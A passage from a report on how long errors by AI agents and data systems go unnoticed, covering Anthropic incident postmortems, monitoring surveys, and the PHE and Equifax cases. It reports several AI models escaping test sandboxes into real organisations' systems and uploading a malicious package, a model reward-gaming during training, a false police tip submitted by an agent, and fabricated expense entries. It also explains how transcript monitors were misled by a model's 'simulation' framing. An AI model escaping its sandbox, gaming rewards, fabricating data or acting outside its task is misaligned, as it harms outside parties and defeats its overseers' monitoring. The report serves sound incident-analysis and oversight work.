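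The same idea works for scheduled jobs. Prometheus' *Alerting*, a guide for users of a monitoring system, recommends an alert when a job has gone without success for long enough to fit at least two full runs. For a job that runs every four hours and takes one hour, that is about ten hours. With such an alert, someone would notice a failing nightly backup in about two days.

A heartbeat check needs a careful definition of success. Meiklejohn's background job ran every 60 seconds to see which concerts had started. At launch the server had no time-zone data, so the job skipped every show without logging an error. A heartbeat that only confirmed each run would have shown no problem, while one that counted concerts switched to "live" would have shown zero on the first night with a show.

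When the gateway that carries the assistant's messages went down for nine hours, three separate alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the emergency one. A second monitor wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was working. Alerts about the gateway now go out by a route that does not depend on it. The nine-hour outage was shorter than the 13 hours Wu gives as the shortest silence, so the published range is not exact.

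In an older case, an engineer at GitLab deleted a database directory on the wrong server, leaving about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes (GitLab, 2017). According to Voss, the regular backups had been failing too, but the receiving mail system had been rejecting the failure notices for months after an unrelated change to email settings. Staff saw no notices and assumed the backups were fine. The most recent usable copy was one that the same engineer happened to have made six hours earlier for another purpose. A daily message confirming success would have been safer, because a missing message would have indicated a problem.

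An alert's trigger can also depend on the part that fails. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that steps in after an error appears in an agent's run and also checks the final answer against what the tools returned. It cut fabrication from 17% to 11% overall, but when tools returned partial data the rate was still 32%, down from 38%. Those runs often contained no visible error, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324. An answer worked out from half a table also agrees with everything the tool returned, so the final check found no mismatch.

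One of Wu's jobs was written, tested and registered but never ran, because somebody had to add it to the scheduler by hand and forgot. It left no log for a monitor to search. Wu's audit now compares the register of jobs with the scheduler's own list and flags any difference. This catches omissions that tests and logs can't reveal, as long as the job is in the register. The code is part of a public package, *openclaw-ontology-engine*.

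Wu at first let the audit correct the differences it found. But the two lists named a job differently, which led the audit to add a duplicate to the scheduler three times, so audits are now only allowed to observe.

Each of these remedies adds software that can itself fail, so Wu made it a rule to try to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one. Over the next five weeks, incidents became rarer while development continued at the same pace. Wu warns that other things changed in the same period. The drop may also be smaller than it appears, because silent failures that began in those weeks had had the least time to be noticed.

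## Incidents reported by AI companies and their users

A company with millions of users has far more people who might notice a fault than Wu's assistant had, but it also receives so many complaints that it can overlook the ones about real faults. Anthropic has published dates for several faults in its products and tests. Where it gave only the date of a repair or disclosure, the table labels the date and gives the latency as a maximum.

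| Incident | Onset | Detection | Latency | Discovery channel | Missing signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Late August (investigation opened) | About 3 weeks | Users' complaints | Quality tests on live servers |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September (repair) | At most 8 days | Investigation after complaints | Scan for out-of-place characters |
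| Faulty choice of the next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September (repairs to two models) | At most 10 and 18 days | Investigation, then more complaints | Tests that tell a working version from a broken one |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April (reversal) | At most 34 days | Users' complaints | Gradual release |
| Claude Code losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April (repair) | At most 15 days | Users' complaints | Alert on failed reuse of stored text |
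| Length limit in Claude Code's instructions | 16 April 2026 | 20 April (reversal) | At most 4 days | Wider tests during an investigation | The same tests before release |
| Earliest break-ins found in July 2026 | April 2026 | 23–24 July | 12–16 weeks | Review of old test runs | Monitoring of every run |
| Break-in that the July review missed | January 2026 | August | 6–8 months | Collecting records for an outside evaluator | Complete list of runs with internet access |
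| Malicious package in a public registry | Not published | About an hour after upload | About an hour | The registry's security systems | Warning to Anthropic |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October (police informed) | At most 81 days | Anthropic | Alert when an agent submits an outside form |

### Three bugs in running the models

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the software that runs Claude, which every agent that uses Claude depends on. On 5 August 2025, this software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs, which could make the answers worse. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic divides traffic among servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing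 it on its own platforms by 16 September.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent.

Anthropic's quality tests missed the bug partly because they did not go through the live servers, so they could not detect that live requests were going to the wrong ones. Anthropic has since said it will test continuously on its production systems. Even a live test could have missed the bug, because with 0.8% of requests affected, the score on a 1,000-question test would have dropped by less than one percentage point on average, which is within its normal variation. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final result can miss a bad step.

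Users noticed the problem sooner, but their complaints were hard to interpret. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Two more bugs began on 25 and 26 August and caused different symptoms on different models. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

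Sorting the complaints by the server that handled each request might have exposed the pattern earlier, much as tracking each topic separately did in Li's tests.

One of the later bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A simple program could have searched for these characters, but the bug still lasted up to eight days. Anthropic has since added a test for them to its release process.

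The other fault was much harder to diagnose. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a fault in how the model picks its next token. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault that it had been hiding. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, so a successful rerun was poor evidence that the model was working correctly. The fault's behavior also depended on what the computer had done just before and whether debugging tools were on.

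Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It did not reverse it for Claude Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing complaints that fitted the same fault. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, so it is unclear whether that model had the fault.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code's users were the main people to notice its problems in the spring of 2026, just as the user of Wu's much smaller system had noticed its errors. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three separate changes.

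On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude Code reasons, because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its own tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, and it explained the change to users inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less capable. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the higher one. The 34 days mostly reflect how long Anthropic took to reverse its decision, since it knew about the change from the start but had misjudged how much users would dislike it.

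The bug of 26 March was a silent failure. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete its older reasoning once, to save computation. Instead, it deleted that reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost its record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed it becoming forgetful and repetitive.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

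This bug also had a side effect that a program could have counted. Claude Code normally saves money by reusing a stored copy of the conversation so far, but each deletion made that copy useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. An alert on failed reuse, tracked separately for each software version, might have identified the faulty release without anyone judging the quality of the answers. However, the effect could have been small in the overall figures, because only idle sessions triggered the bug.

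The last change was an instruction, added on 16 April, that limited the length of Claude's messages. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic could have run these tests before the release, and it now plans to run a broad set for every such change.

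The company had been investigating complaints since early March, before the memory bug appeared, but the bug still lasted 15 days. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The existing complaints probably made the new bug harder to notice, because a rise in complaints stands out less when there are already many. An open investigation is also weak evidence that a particular fault has been detected, since it may concern a different one.

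Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code behind the memory bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is promising for review before release, but the engineers already knew that the code was faulty, and Anthropic did not report a false-alarm rate.

### Test runs that nobody had read

The longest delays in the table come from cybersecurity tests in which models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations.

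On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Nothing inside Anthropic had prompted it to look for similar incidents, but two days after this disclosure it began searching 141,006 of its past test runs. It found suspicious runs that day and stopped its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July, it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

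The search took about a day, but nobody started it for 12 to 16 weeks. The delay depended on when OpenAI made its announcement, and would presumably have been a month longer if OpenAI had made it a month later.

The transcripts contained the evidence all along. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs, so a random sample of 2%, for example, would have had only an 11% chance of including any of those runs. Live monitoring would have left plenty of time to act, because each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

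The July search missed a break-in from January. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the search had not covered. One of them contained the break-in. Because that run was not on the list to be searched, a better reader of transcripts would not have helped.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

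Someone may have seen signs of the misconfiguration before the July review, though Anthropic states that neither it nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew of it before then. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone at either company saw unusual activity before 23 July, including unexpected outgoing traffic, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. The letter repeats a question that, according to the office, Anthropic left unanswered in its earlier reply. If anyone did see such traffic, part of the delay came from a failure to act on it.

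One of the three July incidents was detected much faster. A model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) links to a news story whose headline credits a man from Vienna with stopping the software. Both accounts could be true if the registry's systems acted on a report from him.

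The removal did not lead anyone to trace the upload to Anthropic, which learned of it only from its July review. The party that sees an error's effect and the party that can stop the agent can therefore notice the error at different times.

### Monitors that read transcripts

Anthropic has since added a live monitor for its cybersecurity tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the recorded incidents, the live ones caught this behaviour reliably. That is a fairly easy test, because the company built the monitors after learning what had happened.

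Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning after a run has ended, caught the other incidents but missed the package upload. It judged that no real harm was taking place because the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Advani's judges had a similar weakness when an agent ended a conversation with a confident message.

A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation has no independent record of what the agent did. The first stage of Anthropic's large search was less exposed to this problem because it scanned transcripts for public network addresses, which are a sign of internet access even if the model's account of it is wrong. Many agents use the internet legitimately, so such a scan can only select runs for closer reading.

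People also need time to judge alerts. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check the tasks on which it trains its models, and people decide what to do about flagged tasks. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for various faults. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier flags as false alarms, which kept the flawed tasks in training longer.

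Close observation can make the delay much shorter. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, one of several signs that it was learning to game its rewards. The company went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared and lost three days of training. If it acted promptly, the behaviour had gone unnoticed for three days at most.

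### A false tip that a spam filter caught

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form saying that it might have information about a case.

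CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after its AI sent it. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, and how long each took is unknown. The tip could have gone unnoticed for less than half of that period, if the company noticed it in July, or for nearly all of it, if the company noticed it in October.

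The spam filter kept a false lead from reaching investigators, who were also the people most likely to complain about it. Had a detective followed up the tip, the police might have discovered its origin much sooner, but the work would have been wasted and a family might have been distressed. A safeguard that discards bad input without telling the sender can reduce the harm from an error but lengthen the time it goes unnoticed. The company running the agent then needs its own record of what the agent sends to outsiders.

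Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers other cases in which models submitted forms or worked around restrictions on real websites. The company says the effects were minimal. It left out the names of the organisations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### Errors with a loud side effect

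Some errors use so much money or computing power that people notice them quickly. In one example, an AI agent ran up a $50,000 cloud bill, according to *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the incident in the trade press, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) explains how it began.

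A financial-services company used an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. Churchill does not say when the incident happened or who noticed it.

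Churchill argues that a dashboard or spending alert would have come too late, and that software should check a fixed limit before every paid call. The calls cost about $3.30 each, so a $500 limit would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds. If an alert had gone out immediately and a person had taken ten minutes to respond, the agent would have spent more than $8,000. A limit set too low would interrupt legitimate work, and the right level depends on what the task normally costs.

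A spending limit is triggered by how much an agent does, so it doesn't catch a wrong action that costs a normal amount. The invoice agent in the opening example read one document a week and would never have reached any sensible limit. Stopping a loop also doesn't show which ledger entries the agent had already changed.

DZone's *I watched an AI agent fabricate $47,000 in expenses* describes a loss of about the same size that took far longer to discover. When an agent that processed receipts could not read one, it invented a plausible restaurant. It created 340 false entries over three weeks, until an accountant noticed them during routine reconciliation. The average entry was about $138, and the agent was processing receipts at its usual rate. The article does not name the company, so the story is hard to verify, but it illustrates why the size of a loss is a poor guide to how soon someone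 will notice it.

### A false report about a ship

An error can also spread because people downstream treat it as fact. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes such a case. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship.

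An analyst misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess the intelligence and that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned US operation.

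The chatbot was not an agent in an automated pipeline, and everyone who received the report could have asked where the claim about the ship's cargo came from. But the preparations to board the ship added no evidence for that claim, just as the spending report added no evidence about the yen invoice.

*The gate that was never there* (Churchill, 2026) summarises CNN's account as saying that aircraft were already in the air when officials realised that AI had generated the report. If that is right, officials were alerted by learning where the claim came from, and a label on the report could have told every reader this from the start. However, showing that the claim was false would have required separate evidence about the cargo.

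When an action can't be undone, detecting the error beforehand matters most. A delay of several weeks may do little damage if the forces stay in port, but an hour can be too long if a boarding party is on its way.

### Which incidents become public

Every incident in the table involves Anthropic's models, possibly because Anthropic publishes more dates than its competitors. A company that keeps no transcripts, or never searches them, will have fewer incidents to report. The table therefore does not show that Anthropic makes more errors than other companies or takes longer to notice them.

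Outsiders discover some cases, usually when an error leaves a trace they can see. Churchill describes how a blogger noticed from network traffic that ZCode, a coding assistant by the Chinese company Z.ai, was uploading users' files without their consent. One upload contained about 42,000 files. Outsiders could not spot a wrong number in a company's private ledger this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case of human misuse in which a few contractors used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route they used had been open for several weeks when an outside tip arrived in April 2026, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

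Collections of public cases probably overrepresent conspicuous errors for the same reason. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, includes 137 incidents with real-world damage. In its chart, 69 of them involve deleted data or destroyed code and 29 involve hidden corruption. The counts are approximate, since the accompanying text gives 65 deletions. A deleted database usually stops something from working, whereas corrupted data may stay in use for months, so the collection cannot establish that deletion is the more common error.

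Case reports also rarely give the number of runs without errors, which is needed to calculate an error rate. The July review is a partial exception, with break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. However, this rate applies only to break-ins during one kind of test, and the search had missed some of the relevant runs. The latencies in the table cannot be averaged into a typical delay, because several are maximums and the table excludes errors that are still hidden.

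Companies' explanations can change as well. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. This change does not affect the dates of the three original incidents, but it does affect the choice of remedy. A sealed test environment would have prevented these break-ins, but a model that explains away contrary evidence could also mislead a monitor in other work.

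## Errors in data pipelines: surveys, field studies and cases

Much of what agents read and write passes through data pipelines, scheduled programs that copy records between systems and combine them into tables. Companies ran these pipelines long before they had agents, and pipeline errors stay hidden for much the same reasons as agent errors.

### Five signals and what they miss

Engineers usually monitor a data pipeline with five signals. Four describe a table: how recently it changed (freshness), how many rows it has (volume), which columns it contains (schema) and what values are in them (distribution). The fifth, lineage, is a map of which tables feed which others.

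| Signal | An error it catches at once | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The nightly job did not run | The job ran on time but loaded yesterday's file again |
| Volume | A load stopped halfway | 500 duplicate rows make up for 500 missing ones |
| Schema | A supplier renamed the "total" column | A supplier began to leave tax out of the total |
| Distribution | Half the prices are suddenly blank | One price is wrong but within the usual range |
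| Lineage | A report still reads a table that engineers have retired | A wrong value follows the correct route |

The misread yen invoice from the opening example would have passed all five checks. The record reached the ledger on the usual evening, added one row, had a number in the amount column, fell within the range of the company's other invoices and came from the expected agent. The checks test whether a table looks normal, and one plausible wrong value does not make it look abnormal.

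A distribution check with a separate range for each supplier could have caught the error. However, a baseline for one supplier relies on far fewer invoices than a company-wide baseline, so it will cause more false alarms, and a new supplier has no baseline.

Data lineage rarely exposes a wrong value, but it can show whether a comparison is worth making. A lineage map of the invoice pipeline would have shown an engineer in advance that the ledger and the spending report share a source, so the same error could appear in both. Once someone finds an error, the map also speeds up the repair by showing which reports need correcting.

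### Polls of data professionals

Monte Carlo, which sells data-monitoring software, has commissioned polls on how long data errors go unnoticed. In March 2023, 68% of 200 data professionals put their average detection time at four hours or more, according to TDWI's *Data Downtime Nearly Doubled Year Over Year, Monte Carlo Survey Says*, an edited press release. That category is too broad to be very useful, since it includes averages of both five hours and five months. Respondents also answered from memory and could count only the errors that someone had found.

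It is unclear whether detection got faster or slower between 2022 and 2023. TDWI gives the 2022 figure as 62%, which would make detection slower in 2023. APMdigest's *Data Engineers Spend 2 Days Per Week Firefighting Bad Data*, which covers the 2022 poll, gives 75%, which would make it faster. The two sources also give different averages for monthly incidents in 2022 (59 and 61), so Monte Carlo may have recalculated the earlier results for a different group of respondents. Even if 62% is right, the six-point rise could be due to chance, because a random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

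TDWI also reports that 74% of respondents said business users find problems first all or most of the time, up from 47% in 2022. But APMdigest describes what seems to be the same 2022 result as nearly half of respondents saying that errors the data team had missed affected business users. An error can affect people who never notice it, so some of the increase may come from a change in the question.

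Monte Carlo's *The State of Data Quality for 2026* still relies on the 2023 poll for its estimate that companies take an average of 15 hours to detect, investigate and resolve an incident. TDWI's account gives 15 hours as the time to resolution and lists detection separately. If TDWI is right, the 15 hours do not include the detection delay.

The company's figures are also inconsistent about how common incidents are. Poll respondents averaged 67 incidents a month across 642 tables, or about 1.25 incidents per table per year. Monte Carlo's records from its customers' systems show about 0.1 per table for the same year. The respondents probably counted many small problems that Monte Carlo would not call significant. Whether such problems are counted strongly affects the average detection time.

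In the 2023 poll, respondents who detected problems in under four hours had more tables than the slower ones (1,269 against 346 on average), possibly because larger organisations have more monitoring and more people reading the results. In the 2022 poll, respondents who ran at least three types of data test every week had 46 incidents a month, compared with 61 for those who tested less. The average for all respondents was also 61, so either very few of them tested this thoroughly or one of the figures is wrong. More testing had no significant correlation with the effect on revenue or business users.

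Precisely's *Why Your AI Infrastructure Isn’t as Ready as You Think* covers a newer and larger survey, of 505 data leaders, but its results are about perceived improvement. For example, 45% of organisations investing in data integration reported better data quality, which doesn't show how long errors went unnoticed.

Monte Carlo's records of how customers respond to alerts are more useful than its polls, although the company chooses which figures to publish. When a channel received more than 50 alerts a week, the response rate fell by 15%, and above 100 it fell by another 20%. People clicked on alerts in chat channels four times as often as on those sent by email. Teams that use chat may already be more attentive, so moving an alert from email to chat might not quadruple the clicks.

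### Measured detection at Microsoft

*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) used a year of incident records from 306 Microsoft cloud services instead of people's recollections. Monitors detected 96.7% of the incidents. On average, incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors caught, and incidents that engineers reported took about 10 times as long. Roughly a tenth of the customer-reported incidents took more than 46 times the average for monitors.

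The first ratio is close to the tenfold difference that Check reported for Azure, but Azure belongs to Microsoft, so the two results may partly describe the same systems. Ganatra and colleagues published ratios without the underlying hours. They also dropped the fastest and slowest 5% of incidents before averaging, which makes the average more stable but removes the incidents that went unnoticed longest.

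To find out why monitors miss incidents or catch them late, they classified 579 repair tasks that engineers completed after serious incidents. Two people labelled a first batch with almost perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 labelled the rest with about 73% accuracy, and people checked the labels that went into the study.

| What was wrong | Share of repair tasks | Share of these incidents that became outages |
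|---|---|---|
| No monitor or alert for the situation | 40% | 26% |
| Missing or unsuitable measurements | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong alert logic, such as too high a threshold | 13% | 41% |
| Existing monitor covered too little | 10% | 35% |
| Poor documentation | 6% | 43% |
| Faulty monitor | 6% | 27% |

The remaining 6% of tasks were unrelated to monitoring. Detection took longest where there was no monitor, or where the measurements it needed did not exist, as expected from the four waits described earlier.

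Of the monitors that engineers added, 45% tracked behaviour specific to one service, and only 29% were basic health checks. A standard set of signals would therefore not have closed many of these gaps. The same is probably true of data pipelines, where a rule such as "this supplier bills in yen" has to come from someone who knows the business.

Without documentation, an alert may not lead to a fix. In many of the outages, a monitor had first raised a less severe alert, but the engineer on call had no guide to what it meant and did not resolve the problem.

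Services that depended on more other services also had more monitoring repairs on average. This is evidence against Wu's argument that complexity has little to do with how long errors stay hidden, but it is weak, because services with more dependencies may have more incidents of every kind. Faulty monitors became more common as services matured, which fits Wu's experience with checks that no longer checked anything.

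Ganatra and colleagues counted an alert as a false alarm if no engineer investigated it. By this definition, the correct spending alert in the invoice example would be a false alarm because it went to a former employee's mailbox. Their false-alarm rates therefore include useful alerts that nobody investigated as well as useless ones.

In the study, services that manage data for monitoring and machine learning lacked monitors less often than other services, but their monitors more often covered too little. Services that run machine-learning models mainly lacked monitors. Engineers then added monitors that checked capacity and whether other services were available, which would not have detected a model receiving wrong data.

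Monitors found 96.7% of incidents at Microsoft, while most of the data professionals in Monte Carlo's poll said that business users usually find problems first. The difference may be partly because a failing cloud service produces error codes and slow responses, while a table with wrong values loads as quickly as a correct one. The 96.7% may also include many minor alerts that nobody investigated.

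### Checks that learn from past data

Companies with hundreds of tables cannot easily set every threshold by hand, and many use software that learns what is normal from each table's history. For example, it might estimate the usual number of new rows for each day of the week and raise an alert when a count falls outside that range. In APMdigest's article, Monte Carlo's technology chief argues that nobody can write a test for every way a pipeline can break. The software can catch an error that nobody anticipated, but only if the error changes something it measures.

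False alarms add up quickly when software watches many measures. Suppose it tracks four measures on each of 642 tables, the average number of tables in the 2023 poll, and sets each measure's expected range to include 99.7% of normal days. Chance will cause about 54 false alarms a week, just above the level at which Monte Carlo saw responses begin to fall. The average respondent had about 15 incidents a week. Even if the checks caught all of them, more than three quarters of the alerts would be false alarms.

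Setting the ranges to include 99.99% of normal days would reduce false alarms to about two a week. If the daily values follow a bell curve, this would make each range about 30% wider, and errors that fall in the added margin would go unnoticed. Real data often have more extreme values than a bell curve does, so false alarms could be considerably more frequent at either setting.

Monte Carlo reports that 34% of the incidents customers examined with its troubleshooting agent were expected variations or intentional changes rather than true errors. The share among all alerts may be higher, because people had probably dismissed some obvious false alarms before using the agent.

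A check that learns its normal range from past data also accepts any error that was already there when it began learning. If a program has always dropped 3% of orders, the check will treat the reduced count as normal. It might even raise an alert when someone fixes the program. Errors that grow slowly can also go unnoticed, because the range shifts with them.

An alert that nobody acts on can stop by itself. If the monitoring software learns from the last 30 days of data, the wrong values gradually enter its history, and within a few weeks it may treat them as normal. The alert then stops, and the operator may assume the problem has gone away.

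Monte Carlo found that customers made 40% fewer manual updates to learned monitors than to those based on hand-written rules. This figure reflects labour saved and doesn't directly measure how many errors each type catches. A company could measure that by planting errors of different sizes in a copy of its past data and running both types of monitor on it. The test should include gradual errors, because using only sudden ones would make the learned monitors look better than they are.

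### Three errors with known dates

Public accounts of incidents often leave out how the problem was noticed. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, had to exclude published reports that explained the cause and the repair but not the detection. It suggests this is because companies often publish these reports to reassure users. Official statements and legal settlements give better dates for the three errors below.

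| Error | Onset | Detection | Latency | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases missing from England's daily figures | 25 September 2020 | Night of 2 October 2020 | About 7 days | Public Health England |
| Wrong credit scores from Equifax | 17 March 2022 | By 22 March 2022 (investigation opened) | At most 5 days | Equifax; what alerted it is unclear |
| Duplicate debts in Equifax's credit files | 1 January 2020 or earlier | Between April and about November 2022 | At least 27 months for the oldest | Equifax, while correcting a related error |

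### England's missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, laboratories in England sent positive COVID-19 test results to Public Health England (PHE), which compiled the daily case figures. The *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October were missing from those figures. *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, a minister's statement to Parliament, attributes this to a failure in the automated transfer of files from the laboratories. Computer Weekly's *Technical glitch causes nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases to go unreported* reports that the cause was a file that exceeded its maximum size.

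PHE found the problem overnight on Friday 2 October, about seven days after it began. Most of the missing cases were from the last few days, so the delay for a typical case was shorter. Contact tracers also needed the missing records to warn people that they may have caught the virus. PHE had passed on all the cases by 1am on Saturday, but The New European reported potential delays of more than a week in reaching thousands of exposed people.

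A freshness check would have passed because new figures arrived every day. A volume check might also have missed the loss, because cases were rising and an incomplete total could still be higher than the previous week's. On average, almost 2,000 cases a day were missing, while the seven-day average of reported cases was 6,260 on 1 October, according to the John O'Groat Journal.

The newspaper also compared this average with the average by date of test, which was 8,688. Nobody could have noticed the gap between these two averages during the failure, because the 8,688 includes the cases that were missing at the time. The gap had also been widening during September, before the files began to fail, which suggests that ordinary reporting delays accounted for part of it.

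The laboratories had an independent record of the positive results, and everyone who tested positive received the result as normal. PHE had established the number of missing cases by the time it announced the problem, but it could have found the loss on the first day if it had compared the number of positives each laboratory sent with the number that reached its own system. Doing this every evening would have needed only two totals per laboratory.

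Patients were unlikely to report a problem because, from their point of view, nothing had gone wrong. The people most affected were contacts whom nobody had called, and they had no way of knowing they should have received a call.

### Equifax's wrong credit scores

Equifax is one of the three major US credit bureaus, which sell lenders information about borrowers. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. Some scoring models rely on information involving dates, such as whether a borrower has ever been 60 days late with a credit card payment. After the change, these models used a fixed date instead of the current one.

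The Pennsylvania Attorney General's settlement with Equifax, *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), states that the company opened an investigation on 22 March, partly fixed the problem on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April. The error therefore went unnoticed for at most five days but continued for another 17 while Equifax investigated and repaired it. The settlement does not state what prompted the investigation, which could have been a monitor, an employee or a lender's complaint.

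The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) cites Equifax's estimates that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* reports that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by at least 25 points. The 139,000 and 300,000 figures are compatible if the second includes scores that rose.

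None of the five signals would have been certain to catch this. The scores arrived on time, in the usual number and format, and most were correct. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), a notice from a company that buys mortgages from lenders, reported that about 12% of scores may have been affected. If those scores had fallen by an average of 10 points, the overall average would have dropped by only 1.2 points, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of an ordinary change in who was applying for credit.

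Lenders found out much later than Equifax. The company began telling them in May, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by Insurance Journal (2022), at least six weeks after the error began. Fannie Mae wrote in a notice on 1 June that Equifax had informed it only recently. The Wall Street Journal made the error public on 2 August, 138 days after it began. By contrast, outsiders were the first to notice the malicious software package described earlier.

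Lenders could not have relied on comparing Equifax's scores with other companies' scores to find the error. Equifax also sold some of the wrong data behind its scores, and other companies used it to calculate their own, so the scores could agree because they contained the same error. Borrowers who followed Equifax's advice to check their credit reports regularly would also have found nothing wrong if, as the company maintains, the error never affected those reports.

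Equifax could have made the best comparison before the release, by running the old and new code on the same sample of borrowers and examining every score that changed. It later analysed how far scores had shifted to estimate how many people the error had affected. A similar analysis before 17 March could have kept the error from reaching any lender. The Pennsylvania settlement requires Equifax to review the testing of any change that might harm credit scores before using it.

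Although the error was detected quickly, Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 4 million people, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) reports. Equifax denies wrongdoing. A judge gave the agreement preliminary approval on 17 August, and the final hearing is set for 22 January 2027, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

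### Duplicate debts and the disputes that could have exposed them

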